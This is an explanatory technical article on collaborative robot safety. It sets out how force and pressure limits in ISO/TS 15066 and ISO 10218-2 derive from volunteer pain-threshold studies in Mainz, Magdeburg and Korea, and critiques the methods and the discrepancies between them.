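# Measuring Robot Collisions Against Human Pain Thresholds: Devices, Limits and Their Use for Learned Robot Policies

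## What a robot contact test measures

A robot contact test measures how hard a robot arm would hit or squeeze a person. The arm strikes an instrument that imitates a hand, a forearm or another body part. A tester then compares the recorded force and pressure with limits based on experiments that pressed on volunteers until it began to hurt. Companies run these tests where robots and people work side by side without a fence.

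Suppose a robot arm carries a gripper across a workbench at 250 mm/s. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) gives that speed as the upper limit for "reduced speed" in the current safety standard for robot installations. A worker reaches in and the gripper hits the back of the worker's hand. If the hand is in mid-air, the arm knocks it aside and the contact ends almost immediately. If the hand is flat on the bench, the gripper traps it there. At 250 mm/s the gripper moves 25 mm in a tenth of a second, roughly the thickness of a hand, so it can squeeze the hand hard even if the robot stops promptly. A tester has to treat the two cases separately because the load on the hand differs, even though the robot is the same.

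Power and force limiting is the safety method that permits such contact. The robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits set for the body region it touches. This method is one of four in *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, known as ISO/TS 15066. Under the other three, the robot stands still while someone is near, a worker leads it by hand, or sensors keep it at a distance. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli's *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), power and force limiting is the only one of the four that accounts for physical contact.

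They also describe it as a rule about the time before the collision. The load on tissue peaks at the instant of deepest compression, so if a robot arrives too fast, nothing it does after that instant can reduce the peak. The integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace, must therefore set the right speed in advance. Hartmann and colleagues also list rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings among the measures in the current standard, and most of these reduce pressure more than force.

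### Why both force and pressure count

Force is the total push, measured in newtons (N); 100 N is about the weight of a 10 kg sack. Pressure is that force divided by the area it acts on. If a smooth gripper housing presses on a hand with 100 N over 10 cm², the mean pressure is 10 N/cm², or about one atmosphere. If a bolt head presses with the same force over 0.5 cm², the mean pressure is 200 N/cm², twenty times as much. The bolt head would hurt much more, but a force sensor under the hand would give the same reading both times.

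A limit on pressure alone would allow too much force when the contact area is large. If the limit were 200 N/cm² (an illustrative figure, not a value from any standard), a contact over 10 cm² could reach 2,000 N, roughly the weight of 200 kg resting on one hand. That force might not mark the skin, but it would probably injure the bones and joints underneath.

So a contact has to pass on both counts, and the contact area determines which limit it reaches first. The two limits coincide at the area

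A = F_limit / p_limit.

*SafePR* (2025), a study of collision detection on a robot whose platform hangs on several parallel legs, uses the ISO force limit of 140 N for sustained contact with the hand. With the made-up pressure limit of 200 N/cm², a contact area of 0.7 cm² reaches both limits at once. The bolt head, at 0.5 cm², reaches the pressure limit at 100 N, below the force limit. The gripper housing reaches the force limit at a mean pressure of only 14 N/cm². Engineers therefore judge small, hard, rounded faces ("semi-sharp" contact) by pressure and larger or softer ones ("blunt" contact) by force.

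Pressure is uneven in real contacts. Under a bolt head, for example, it tends to be highest near the rim, so the mean pressure (force divided by area) understates the pressure on the skin there. Testers therefore look for the peak pressure, the highest local value anywhere in the contact area, and they need a sensor that maps pressure across that area instead of recording only the total force.

### Free and fixed collisions

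In a free collision the struck body part can recoil, while in a fixed collision a table, a wall or another part of the machine holds it in place. COVR, a European project on the safety of robots in shared spaces, wrote the test protocols *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) for free collisions and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) for fixed ones.

A graph of force against time looks quite different in the two cases. When the gripper hits a hand in mid-air, the graph shows one narrow hump. The force rises steeply from the first touch as the tissue compresses and the hand speeds up, and it peaks when the hand and gripper are moving equally fast. Then the tissue springs back, the hand moves ahead of the gripper, and the force drops to zero, or close to it if the arm keeps pushing.

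With the hand on the bench, the force curve starts with a similar steep rise but peaks higher for the same arm at the same speed, because none of the robot's energy goes into moving the hand. The force then falls to a steady level rather than to zero, because the motors keep pressing the hand against the bench, and it stays there until the controller stops or reverses the arm. If the arm closes very slowly, the initial peak disappears and the force ramps up to the steady level.

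These two kinds of loading are usually called transient contact, for the short impact, and quasi-static contact, for the slow or sustained squeeze, also known as clamping or pinching. According to Zanella and colleagues, the force and pressure limits for transient contact are at least twice the quasi-static ones, because tissue is thought to tolerate a brief load better than a lasting one. For the hand, *SafePR* gives force limits of 280 N for transient contact and 140 N for quasi-static contact.

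The boundary between transient and quasi-static contact is less clear. ISO/TS 15066 defines contact as quasi-static if the robot can clamp the body part against something, and transient if the body part can recoil or retract. These definitions give no duration, but Zanella and colleagues report a time criterion from the same specification, under which transient contacts last less than 0.5 s. The hand on the bench then fits both categories, because the first force spike is brief but the hand is trapped. Zanella and colleagues also describe a collision as a transient phase followed by a quasi-static one, which suggests that a tester can apply the higher limit to the spike and the lower limit to the sustained force after it.

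Some contacts are hard to classify. In the experiments for *SafePR*, the robot clamped a fixed pylon. *SafePR* treats this as quasi-static contact but acknowledges that the label is debatable. A person's arm in the same position could have pulled away from the closing joint. If the contact counts as transient, the higher force limit applies and the robot could run at 1.8 to 2.6 m/s, seven to ten times the reduced speed of the opening example. A robot's productivity can therefore depend heavily on a judgement about whether someone could pull an arm out in time. The Belgian technology centre Sirris advises integrators to make that judgement explicitly for every contact situation in their risk assessment.

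### From the volunteer to the robot's speed

A robot contact test measures the load on an instrument, which the tester compares with a limit. Four successive links connect that load to human pain, and the text below covers them in order.

Researchers measure pain thresholds by pressing a probe against a volunteer's body until the sensation changes from pressure to pain. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), defines the pain threshold as this point of change. Most of the present figures come from a study of 100 healthy adults. Committees used such measurements, along with older literature on injuries, to create a table of permitted forces and pressures for each region of the body. DGUV also allows for a criterion at the onset of injury, meaning a swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk in the application.

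The third link is the measuring device, known in standards as a pressure-force measurement device (PFMD). It has a spring and a rubber pad that compress like a body part, a force sensor, and a film that records the pressure. The last link is the robot's speed. If the readings exceed the limits, the integrator slows the arm down, or changes the shape or padding of the part that struck the device, and tests again. The integrator can also calculate a permitted speed without a contact test, using the limit, the stiffness of the tissue and the moving masses.

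Each link rests on an assumption that could fail independently of the others. The volunteers in the main study felt a slow push, whereas a robot usually hits a person suddenly. The limits have to apply to people who did not take part in the study. The device has to deform roughly as flesh does, or even an accurate reading will not reflect a collision with a person. The motion in the test has to match the motion the robot will later make in front of a person, which is easy to arrange with a fixed program but much harder with a learned policy, a controller trained from data that chooses the robot's movements while it runs.

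### The standards and their status

Three ISO documents govern robot contact tests. The oldest, ISO/TS 15066, dates from February 2016. It was the first international document to set limits for power and force limiting, and it built on an earlier recommendation from the German accident insurers. In the introduction, ISO described collaborative operation as a developing field and expected the limit values to change in later editions.

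The main standard is ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, which replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. Hartmann and colleagues write that the new edition fully absorbed ISO/TS 15066, while ISO says it absorbed "most of the requirements". The difference hardly matters for contact limits, because Zanella and colleagues found that the methods for quasi-static and transient contact went into Annex M unchanged, and they treat the two documents as interchangeable on this point.

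Hartmann and colleagues read clause 6.3.3 of the new standard as requiring integrators to measure the forces and pressures of contact events, which the 2011 edition did not require. But Annex M, which contains the limits everybody measures against, and Annex N, which covers how to validate an installation, are both "informative", ISO's term for guidance.

The 2025 edition also changed what a test can certify. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard, reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. ISO defines an application to include the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the machinery around them. This makes sense because an arm that passes with a smooth gripper may fail when the same arm carries a part with a protruding screw. The definition also makes the task program part of what is tested, but a learned policy has no task program in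 the ordinary sense.

ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), or ISO/PAS 5672:2023, covers methods for measuring and analysing forces and pressures, and the characteristics of the measuring devices. Its purpose, as stated in the introduction, is to help people apply the other two documents. The annexes work through two examples, a pick-and-place application and a mobile picker. The document does not prescribe a device design or explain how to identify the contacts that need testing, so identifying them remains part of the integrator's risk assessment.

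None of the three was written for robots in the home. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces where operators are working adults and the public has restricted or no access. ISO/PAS 5672 extends to professional service robots but not to consumer or medical robots, although ISO notes that its methods could be used for those where appropriate.

In June 2026 all three documents were still in force. ISO listed the 2025 standard and the measurement specification as published, with no successor to either in preparation. ISO confirmed ISO/TS 15066 in 2022 and did not withdraw it when the 2025 standard took over its content, but now marks it "to be revised". The revision, ISO/AWI 15066-1, has the working title *Collaborative Safety* in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, which dates its start to 23 June 2025. A year later it was still a registered project without a committee draft, so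 a finished replacement by the end of 2026 is unlikely. A related draft on contact with all kinds of moving machinery, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), went back to its committee in February 2026.

The new project covers biomechanical thresholds and data. The 2016 specification had to rely on literature and estimated factors for its impact limits, but DGUV reports that its institute and the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, have since determined impact limits by experiment. They have submitted the results to the standards committees for the next revision.

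## How volunteers' pain thresholds were measured

Yamada and colleagues in Japan measured volunteers' pain thresholds for robot safety as early as 1996. Most of the current data come from three later groups. A team at the University of Mainz studied 100 adults in a project that ran from 2011 to 2014, and the pressure limits for slow contact in ISO/TS 15066 are based on that study. The Fraunhofer IFF and university doctors in Magdeburg tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019 and added impact tests. Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea published three more trials between 2019 and 2024.

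These groups used two kinds of machine. An algometer presses slowly into the body, as a gripper does when it traps a hand on a bench. A pendulum strikes the body and bounces off, which is closer to a hit in mid-air.

### Pressing with an algometer

The Magdeburg algometer is a rod with a small contact face at its tip and a hand crank that drives it forward. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe how a test is run. The supervisor first uses anatomical landmarks to mark the spot on the skin. The point on the back of the hand, for example, lies a third of the way from the middle knuckle to the wrist. Straps and vacuum cushions then hold the body part in a rigid socket, and the supervisor lines up the rod at right angles to the skin. The volunteer puts on a sleep mask and headphones that play nature sounds, and holds a switch with three settings.

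The second setting connects the crank to the rod. While the volunteer keeps the switch there, the supervisor turns the crank and tries to advance the rod at 1 mm/s. When the pressure becomes slightly painful, the volunteer pushes the switch to its third setting, and the rod springs back at once. A force sensor behind the contact face measures the force at that moment, and a second sensor measures how far the face has sunk into the tissue. The supervisor waits at least 45 seconds before pressing the same spot again.

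The contact face matters as much as the machine. All three groups have used the same hard face, an aluminium square of 14 × 14 mm with edges rounded to a 2 mm radius, so their results should be comparable. A thin film on this face maps the pressure, which gives the pressure thresholds for semi-sharp contact. The Magdeburg team also used a foam disc, 30 mm across, to measure the force thresholds for blunt contact. The disc spreads the load so evenly that it needs no film.

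Behrens and Pliske describe their algometer as the one Mainz had used, but the two teams operated it differently. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the Mainz device automatically raised the force by 2 to 5 N per second. The Magdeburg team pressed at a steady speed instead, which changes how long each test lasts because some parts of the body are much softer than others. In Magdeburg the square sank an average of 2 mm into the forehead before it hurt, and 48 mm into the abdomen. At 1 mm/s, the forehead test takes about two seconds and the abdomen test takes most of a minute. If the force rose by 4 N per second, both would take around ten seconds.

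The speed affects the result because the force keeps rising while the volunteer reacts. On the forehead, at 1 mm/s, the force climbs by roughly 23 N every second, so a reaction time of a quarter of a second would add about 6 N to a mean threshold of 47 N. On the abdomen, the same delay would add almost nothing. Hand cranking makes this worse. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used the Magdeburg algometer again in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* and found that their operator could not keep the force rising evenly.

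### Striking with a pendulum

By the time an impact hurts, the force has already peaked, so a volunteer cannot stop it halfway. The Magdeburg team therefore delivered separate impacts, each slightly harder than the one before.

The pendulum is a weight that hangs from two parallel bars, each 0.8 m long, so that its front face stays upright as it swings. A lever with thirty notches sets its starting height. The top speed is 1.25 m/s, which corresponds to a drop of 8 cm. The supervisor releases the weight, catches it as it rebounds, hooks it one step higher and releases it again about five seconds later. The speed goes up by 0.05 m/s each time, or by 0.01 m/s for the head as a precaution. The series ends when the volunteer says "stop".

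The team tested the volunteers with two pendulum masses, about 16.5 kg and 6.5 kg. Both are within the usual range for a collaborative robot's effective mass, which is the mass the arm presents along the direction of impact. The heavy pendulum came first, and the light one followed at least three days later. Tests with the light pendulum could start at the speed that had caused pain with the heavy one, because the lower mass made the impact much weaker. The team then pooled the results for both masses to keep the limits simple.

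Because the load rises in steps, the pendulum never finds the threshold itself. Let L be the peak force in the last painless impact and R the peak force in the impact that hurt. All anyone knows is that the threshold z lies between them. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. Behrens and Pliske took the midpoint:

z ≈ (L + R) / 2.

Suppose an impact at 0.60 m/s peaks at 90 N and does not hurt, and the next, at 0.65 m/s, peaks at 98 N and does. The estimated pain threshold is the midpoint, 94 N, which can be wrong by at most 4 N. The team could calculate a midpoint only when a volunteer had both a painless and a painful impact. If the first impact hurt, they used half its peak force (R/2). If even the fastest impact did not hurt, they used its peak force (L), which understates the threshold of the least sensitive people.

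The percentage error is larger for sensitive spots, where pain starts at lower speeds. Peak force grows roughly in proportion to speed, so a step from 0.60 to 0.65 m/s raises the force by about 8%, while a step from 0.10 to 0.15 m/s raises it by about 50%. The smaller speed steps used on the head therefore also made the head estimates more precise.

A more basic objection is that the Magdeburg volunteers were strapped in, so the struck hand could not fly back as it would in a free collision. The team answered that the pendulum recoils instead, which produces a similar short pulse of force. They conceded that exactly reproducing a free collision would need a pendulum matched to the mass of each body part.

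In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024), a Korean group, swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32, whose bodies were free to move. The men sat in a chair for the arm test and stood holding a support for the thigh test. Impacts began at 0.8 m/s and could rise to 2 m/s. The tests used two solid aluminium contact faces, a cylinder with a 40 mm radius and a wedge whose edge had a 5 mm radius. The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder. The force took 29 to 41 milliseconds to peak, depending on the body part and the contact face.

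The men in the 2024 trial reported pain at higher forces than the Magdeburg volunteers had. The peak force at a given speed was also higher, even though the pendulum was lighter than the heavier of the two used in Magdeburg. Recoil does not explain the higher peaks, since a limb that gives way should take a smaller peak force. The aluminium faces probably do, because they are harder than the foam disc and the cylinder also touches more skin. The high starting speed is also a weakness. If someone felt pain at the first impact, the trial estimated their pain threshold as half that impact's peak force. The main check on the Magdeburg impact data therefore covers only two body locations and only young men.

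### What the volunteers could take

Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) report the Mainz study in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. They tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 57 men and 43 women, of whom 40 worked in the metal industry. They pressed slowly on 29 locations on each person's body, in three rounds. At the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 N, and the middle 80% of thresholds ran from 9 to 26 N. At the pad of the forefinger, the median was 58 N, and the middle 80% ran from 35 to 102 N. Most of this variation came from differences between people. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, and age made little difference.

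The Magdeburg team tested five groups of volunteers because its funding came in stages. The team pressed the foam disc slowly against the trunk and limbs of the first group, which had 41 people. Two groups of 20 received impacts on the limbs and parts of the trunk. Another group of 20 received impacts on the head and the front of the trunk, and slow pressing with the disc on the head. The last group, of 11, repeated the Mainz test with the hard square as a control. The team collected about 29,000 individual results at 28 locations.

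The table gives mean thresholds from Behrens and Pliske for four of these locations, with the standard deviation of the single tests.

| Location | Slow, square: peak pressure (N/cm²) | Impact, square: peak pressure (N/cm²) | Slow, disc: force (N) | Impact, disc: force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 75 ± 53 | 141 ± 98 | 77 ± 59 | 116 ± 100 |
| Abdomen | 34 ± 27 | 49 ± 24 | 43 ± 28 | 64 ± 40 |
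| Forearm muscle | 60 ± 77 | 118 ± 49 | 83 ± 46 | 146 ± 64 |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 147 ± 96 | 381 ± 207 | 113 ± 52 | 207 ± 101 |

The standard deviations are very large. When the disc was pressed slowly against the forearm, pain began at forces ranging from 20 N to 325 N. For the square on the forearm, a few very high values push the standard deviation above the mean, while the median is only 35 N/cm². The mean threshold therefore poorly predicts what a particular worker will feel, and the committees that set limits had to decide how many people a limit should cover.

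People tolerated more force in an impact than in a slow squeeze, and more from the disc than from the square. To put numbers on both effects, Behrens and Pliske fitted a regression for each location:

ln z = β₀ + β₁x_L + β₂x_S + γ_i + ε.

Here z is the force at the onset of pain, x_L is 1 for slow pressing and 2 for an impact, and x_S is 1 for the square and 2 for the disc. γ_i accounts for how much more or less sensitive each person is than average, and ε is the remaining error. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the force, each effect multiplies the force. For the forearm muscle, β₁ is 0.455 and β₂ is 0.611. An impact therefore has to reach e^0.455, or about 1.6 times, the force of slow pressing before it hurts, and the disc has to reach about 1.8 times the force of the square.

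Both effects were statistically significant at all 28 locations. The multiplier for impacts ranged from 1.2 at the pelvic bone to 2.7 at the end joint of the forefinger, so the standard's doubling for transient contact is too high for some body parts and conservative for others. These figures are less certain than their statistical significance suggests, because at most locations different groups of people took the slow and impact tests.

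Behrens and Pliske attribute the effect of the contact face's size to how the spinal cord adds up signals from pain nerves. The total can pass the pain threshold through a few strong signals from a small area or many weak ones from a large area. According to this explanation, a smaller face should always cause pain at a lower force than a larger one.

Lucas and colleagues pressed aluminium squares of 7, 14 and 24 mm into the arms and hands of 11 men. The middle size needed the most force to cause pain at all six locations. On the upper arm just above the elbow, the mean thresholds were 20 N for the small square, 64 N for the middle one and 32 N for the large one. An anaesthetic cream that numbed the top 1 to 2 mm of skin raised the thresholds for the small and large squares but made no clear difference for the middle one. Lucas and colleagues suspect a shift from pain in the skin to pain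 in deeper tissue, but they leave the mechanism open.

The pressure limits are based on measurements with the 14 mm square. If that is the least painful size, thresholds measured with it are too high for other shapes. But the evidence for this is thin. At the same spot above the elbow, the same square gave a mean threshold of only 38 N in the Magdeburg control group, which included five women. Using that value would remove most of the gap between the 14 mm and 24 mm squares.

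### Why Mainz and Magdeburg disagree

The Magdeburg control group was meant to show that the two German teams would get the same results from the same test, but their pressure results differed. The next table compares the peak pressures, in N/cm², at which nine out of ten people have begun to feel pain. The Magdeburg team calculated its figures once for the mix of men and women in Mainz and once for men only. The men-only figures can be compared with those in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), for which Park, Han and colleagues pressed the same square into 15 locations on 90 Korean men.

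| Location | Mainz | Magdeburg, same mix | Park and colleagues | Magdeburg, men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 176 | 164 | 150 | 230 |
| Abdomen | 335 | 49 | 122 | 71 |
| Forearm muscle | 251 | 83 | not tested | 122 |
| Back of the hand | 279 | 238 | 288 | 260 |

Averaged over all locations, the Mainz pressures are 181% higher than the Magdeburg ones. Park's are 20% higher than Magdeburg's on average, but 82% higher at the base of the neck and 49% lower at the shin. The Mainz and Magdeburg pressures agree well on the forehead and the back of the hand, where bone lies just under the skin, but differ over soft tissue, most of all at the abdomen.

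The volunteers in Mainz and Magdeburg stopped the test at similar forces, but the measured pressures differed widely. At the chewing muscle, the median force at the onset of pain was 15 N in Mainz and 14 N in Magdeburg, while the median peak pressures were 66 and 26 N/cm². At the pad of the forefinger, the forces were 58 and 47 N, and the pressures were 185 and 53 N/cm². The similar forces rule out a difference in how the volunteers judged pain, so the disagreement in pressure must come from the film or the processing of its data.

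The Magdeburg team checked the peak pressure Mainz reported for the abdomen, 335 N/cm², against the force threshold Mainz reported there, 36 N. That force spread over the 1.96 cm² square gives a mean pressure of 18 N/cm², so the peak would be eighteen times the mean. A soft abdomen should even out the pressure that builds up at the edges of a hard face. In Magdeburg, the peak at the abdomen was a little over twice the mean.

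Estimated values are one possible cause of the sevenfold difference. The film bends over the rounded edges of the square and leaves parts of them uncovered. Both teams filled these gaps by interpolating from neighbouring points. The Magdeburg team then rescaled the whole map so that it added up to the measured force, which tends to lower the peaks. They began a computer simulation to check the estimates at the corners but did not have the budget to finish it, so they could not say whether the estimates were right. Since both teams filled the gaps in similar ways, interpolation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Muttray and colleagues also corrected their film data for shear and modelled the pressure distribution, and a difference at that stage could matter more.

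The gap between the Magdeburg and Mainz results is too wide to be due to chance, even though the control group had only eleven people. The Magdeburg team estimated the pressure at which three quarters of people would feel pain at the abdomen, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 81 N/cm². The corresponding Mainz value is 140 N/cm². A labelling error would not explain the gap either. The Magdeburg team noticed that the Mainz researchers had published one set of figures as both the 80th and the 90th percentile, and assumed that the 90th was correct. If the 80th was correct, the true gap is even larger.

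Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommended their own values for future standards. Their impact results for the abdomen support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. People normally tolerate more pressure in an impact than in slow pressing, yet three quarters of the Magdeburg volunteers had felt pain from an impact by about 50 N/cm², far below the Mainz value for slow pressing. But the impact pressures came from the same type of film and the same processing as the control group's, so if the Magdeburg method reads too low, both sets of results are affected.

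The Korean results are a better test because they come from a different laboratory with different equipment. Park and colleagues' results support the Magdeburg figures, as do those of Han, Park and colleagues (2022). For *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han's team pressed a rigid box-shaped probe into 29 locations on 40 men in their twenties. Three quarters of these men had felt pain at the abdomen by 39 N/cm², compared with 40 in Magdeburg and 140 in Mainz. At the thigh muscle, the figures were 71, 78 and 250. The Mainz pressures, which went into the standard, are probably too high for soft tissue by a factor of about three, though nobody has yet found the error.

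### The stopping point

A measured pain threshold depends on how much pain the volunteer is told to wait for, and the teams gave somewhat different instructions. The Magdeburg team told volunteers to wait for slight pain, which Lucas and colleagues equate with level 1 on a numerical pain scale. Park and colleagues trained their volunteers to stop at 4 or 5 on a scale where 10 is unbearable, and described that level as half the pain of shutting a toe in a door.

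In each test, Han and colleagues recorded the force at which the man first felt pain and the highest force he could bear. With a soft cylindrical probe on the forehead, three quarters of the men had felt pain by 111 N, and three quarters had reached their limit by 413 N. At the abdomen, the corresponding forces were 37 and 149 N. Because the force roughly quadruples between first pain and the limit, telling volunteers to wait slightly longer can raise the measured threshold considerably.

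Park's later stopping point should have raised the thresholds, but two thirds of the volunteers were under 30, and these younger men had thresholds 3 to 33% lower than those of the older men. The two effects may have partly cancelled out, which would make the agreement between Park and Magdeburg partly luck.

When Lucas and colleagues pressed the same spot on a person three times, the results typically varied by about 14%, much less than results differed between people. Subjective judgement therefore adds relatively little noise. It mainly shifts all of a team's results up or down together.

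The masks and headphones were similarly meant to keep volunteers from tensing their muscles as the pendulum approached, because tension can change the pain threshold substantially. The measured thresholds are therefore those of relaxed people, and a worker who is gripping a heavy part or sees the arm approach may react differently. Even with a mask on, a volunteer learns after a few swings that each impact will be harder than the last, and may say "stop" early in anticipation.

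Slight pain came before injury. The Magdeburg tests caused no injuries. Park and colleagues photographed the skin after every test and found mostly dents and redness, none of which lasted until the next day. In Mainz, 12,047 measurements left 10 people with a total of 16 small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf. None appeared before the second round, so repeated pressing may have contributed.

### Who and what the tests left out

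*Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (DGUV, 2015) treats the 100 Mainz volunteers as a representative group. Muttray and colleagues more cautiously describe the thresholds as safe for healthy people and warn against simply applying them to people who are ill. No team tested children or people beyond working age. The medical checks also excluded many people who work. Han and colleagues, for instance, turned away anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or an allergic disease, and anyone who was or might become pregnant. Some of these conditions, and some medicines, could make a person bruise more easily or feel pain later, which would make slight pain an unreliable warning.

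Women are also under-represented. They made up 43 of the 100 volunteers in Mainz and 44 of the 112 in Magdeburg, but none of the 167 in the three Korean trials. In the Magdeburg data, thresholds differed between men and women at 14 of the 24 locations in the final analysis, which merged the two hands. For slow pressing with the disc, men's thresholds were about 1.7 times women's at the abdomen and 1.3 times at the forearm muscle. Too few people may have been tested at the other ten locations to detect a difference. According to earlier research that the Magdeburg team cites, a study needs at least 41 men and 41 women for a 70% chance of detecting such a difference, but the largest Magdeburg group had 41 people in total.

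Some of the Magdeburg thresholds are based on very few people. All the slow pressure thresholds come from the 11 people in the control group, and the impact thresholds for the chest muscle come from 10 men, because the team did not test women there. A single experimenter carried out every test, which kept the procedure uniform but made it impossible to tell how much the results depended on that person.

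The tests also covered very little skin. Sensitivity to pain can change over short distances, so each threshold strictly applies only to the marked spot. A robot can strike anywhere on the forearm, but the Magdeburg tests included just two points there and a third in the crook of the elbow.

The neck muscle is the most serious gap in the measurements. The Magdeburg doctors ruled out any test on it, because nerves that control vital functions run close by and a blow could make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. The Mainz and Korean teams pressed on the neck slowly, but none of these groups struck it. Behrens and Pliske estimated the missing values by multiplying those for the chewing muscle by 1.1, because the two muscles had similar force thresholds in the Mainz tests. The Magdeburg team later multiplied the values for the temple by 1.2 instead. For slow pressure, the first method gave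 30 N/cm² and the second gave 60 N/cm².

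## How pain data became force and pressure limits

Only the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066's table come from tests in which volunteers signalled when it began to hurt. The force limits come from older literature on injuries, and the impact limits are the slow-contact limits multiplied by two. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet for companies, contains the table that ISO adopted, with notes on the origin of each column.

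The table below covers five of the 12 body regions. The pressure limits apply to 29 individual points and the force limits to whole regions, so a region can have several pressure limits but only one force limit. The impact columns already include the multiplier.

| Body region | Slow: peak pressure (N/cm²) | Slow: force (N) | Impact: peak pressure (N/cm²) | Impact: force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
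| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no value | no value |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 240–340 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 280 | 220 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 180–190 | 160 | 360–380 | 320 |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 380–600 | 280 |

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the same slow-contact force limits for all 12 regions.

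### Where the numbers came from

The pressure limits come from the Mainz study of 100 adults. The limit for each point on the body is the pressure at which three quarters of the volunteers had reported pain.

DGUV attributes the force limits to its research institute's survey of 180 publications. These limits refer to the onset of injuries less severe than grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), the lowest grade, which covers minor injuries.

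The Mainz measurements can hardly have shaped the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, although DGUV, on its web page about the Mainz project, and Zanella and colleagues credit the project with both the force and the pressure limits. BGIA (2009), the accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, had already published force limits for collaborative robots in recommendations that it last revised in February 2011, when the Mainz project was only starting. Nine of the 12 force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are identical to BGIA's, and the other three differ by 5 or 10 N.

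BGIA called its figures "orientation values" that future research might change. It set them partly by analogy with limits for closing edges, where a moving part such as a powered door can trap someone. It aimed to prevent bloody wounds, fractures and anything worse than AIS grade 1, so it accepted bruises. A contact at the force limit may therefore hurt a good deal and still meet that aim.

It was also impossible to derive impact thresholds from the available literature, according to Behrens and Elkmann (2019). In *From Head to Toe*, they describe a search through more than 800 sources published up to 2013. They kept only ethically approved studies in which volunteers suffered a bruise at worst. Few of these covered impacts, and the studies did not clearly specify what level of harm their figures referred to.

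BGIA's table also had pressure limits, but ISO adopted the much higher Mainz values. The limit rose from 35 to 140 N/cm² for the abdomen and from 50 to at least 180 for the forearm. The Magdeburg control group's results were closer to BGIA's limits, with three quarters below about 40 N/cm² at the abdomen and 60 at the forearm muscle. This may be a coincidence, because BGIA was trying to prevent injury rather than pain, and its limit for the forehead (30 N/cm²) is far below the 110 measured in Magdeburg.

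For the impact multiplier, DGUV cites a Japanese study of pain tolerance by Yamada and colleagues (1997) and a paper on crushing points by Mewes and Mauser (2003). According to DGUV, the factor in the literature is at least two and usually higher, so two is a cautious choice. But the impact forces BGIA published in 2009 were only 1.0 to 1.5 times its slow-contact forces. DGUV does not explain the change, which was large for some body regions. The impact limit rose from 220 to 320 N for the lower arm and from 250 to 440 N for the thigh.

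### The head and neck

The skull, forehead and face have limits for slow contact but no impact multiplier. In 2009 BGIA allowed impacts of up to 175 N on the forehead and 90 N on the face. DGUV now tells integrators to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch the head, even if someone misuses the installation in a foreseeable way. If they cannot fully rule out such contact, they have to minimize it and measure it. The robot must never touch sensitive areas such as the eyes or the larynx.

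It is less clear which limit applies to such a measurement. A moving arm that hits a forehead causes an impact, and the table gives no impact limit for the forehead. On a cautious reading, the slow-contact limit of 130 N applies even to the first force spike.

The rules for the neck are inconsistent. Behrens and Elkmann write that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow impacts to the head or neck, but DGUV's table gives the neck the same multiplier of two as the trunk and limbs. This puts the impact limit for the side and back of the neck at 300 N. Behrens and Pliske, whose team did not test the neck muscle, estimated its limit for a blunt impact at 80 N. No pain measurement supports the 300 N limit. BGIA also set a separate limit of 35 N for the front of the neck, which DGUV's later table omits.

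### Who feels pain at the limit

About three quarters of the Mainz volunteers had already begun to feel pain at the pressure limit, so a contact within the limits may still cause most workers some pain.

A limit set at a higher percentile of pain thresholds protects fewer people, because a person is free of pain only while the load stays below that person's threshold. To keep three quarters of people free of pain, the committee would have had to choose the 25th percentile. The percentile is easy to misread because in many other designs a higher one protects more people. A doorway built for the 75th percentile of height, for example, lets three quarters of people walk through upright.

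The choice is easier to defend because the volunteers stopped at slight pain and these contacts are supposed to be rare accidents. But it works as intended only if the underlying pressures are right, and the Mainz pressures are probably about three times too high for soft tissue, as discussed in the previous section. At 14 of the 28 locations tested in the Magdeburg control group, the slow-contact pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066 is higher than every pain threshold that Behrens and Pliske recorded there. At the abdomen, for example, the limit is 140 N/cm² and the highest of 38 results was 131. The group had only 11 members, so a larger one would probably include a few people with higher thresholds. Even so, well over three quarters of people would probably feel pain at these limits.

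### Calculating the percentile

The Magdeburg team later fitted a formula to its data that gives the limit for any percentile and any mix of men and women. It uses the log-logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for the logarithm of the pain threshold, which allows for a long tail of people who tolerate very high loads. The formula is

ln y = β₀ + β₁x + α ln(q / (1 − q)).

Here y is the load at which a share q of the group has begun to feel pain, and x is the share of men. β₀ sets the general level for the body location, β₁ is the difference between men and women, and α describes how widely people vary. For a blunt impact on the forearm muscle, the team's estimates give

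ln y = 4.77 + 0.22x + 0.20 ln(q / (1 − q)).

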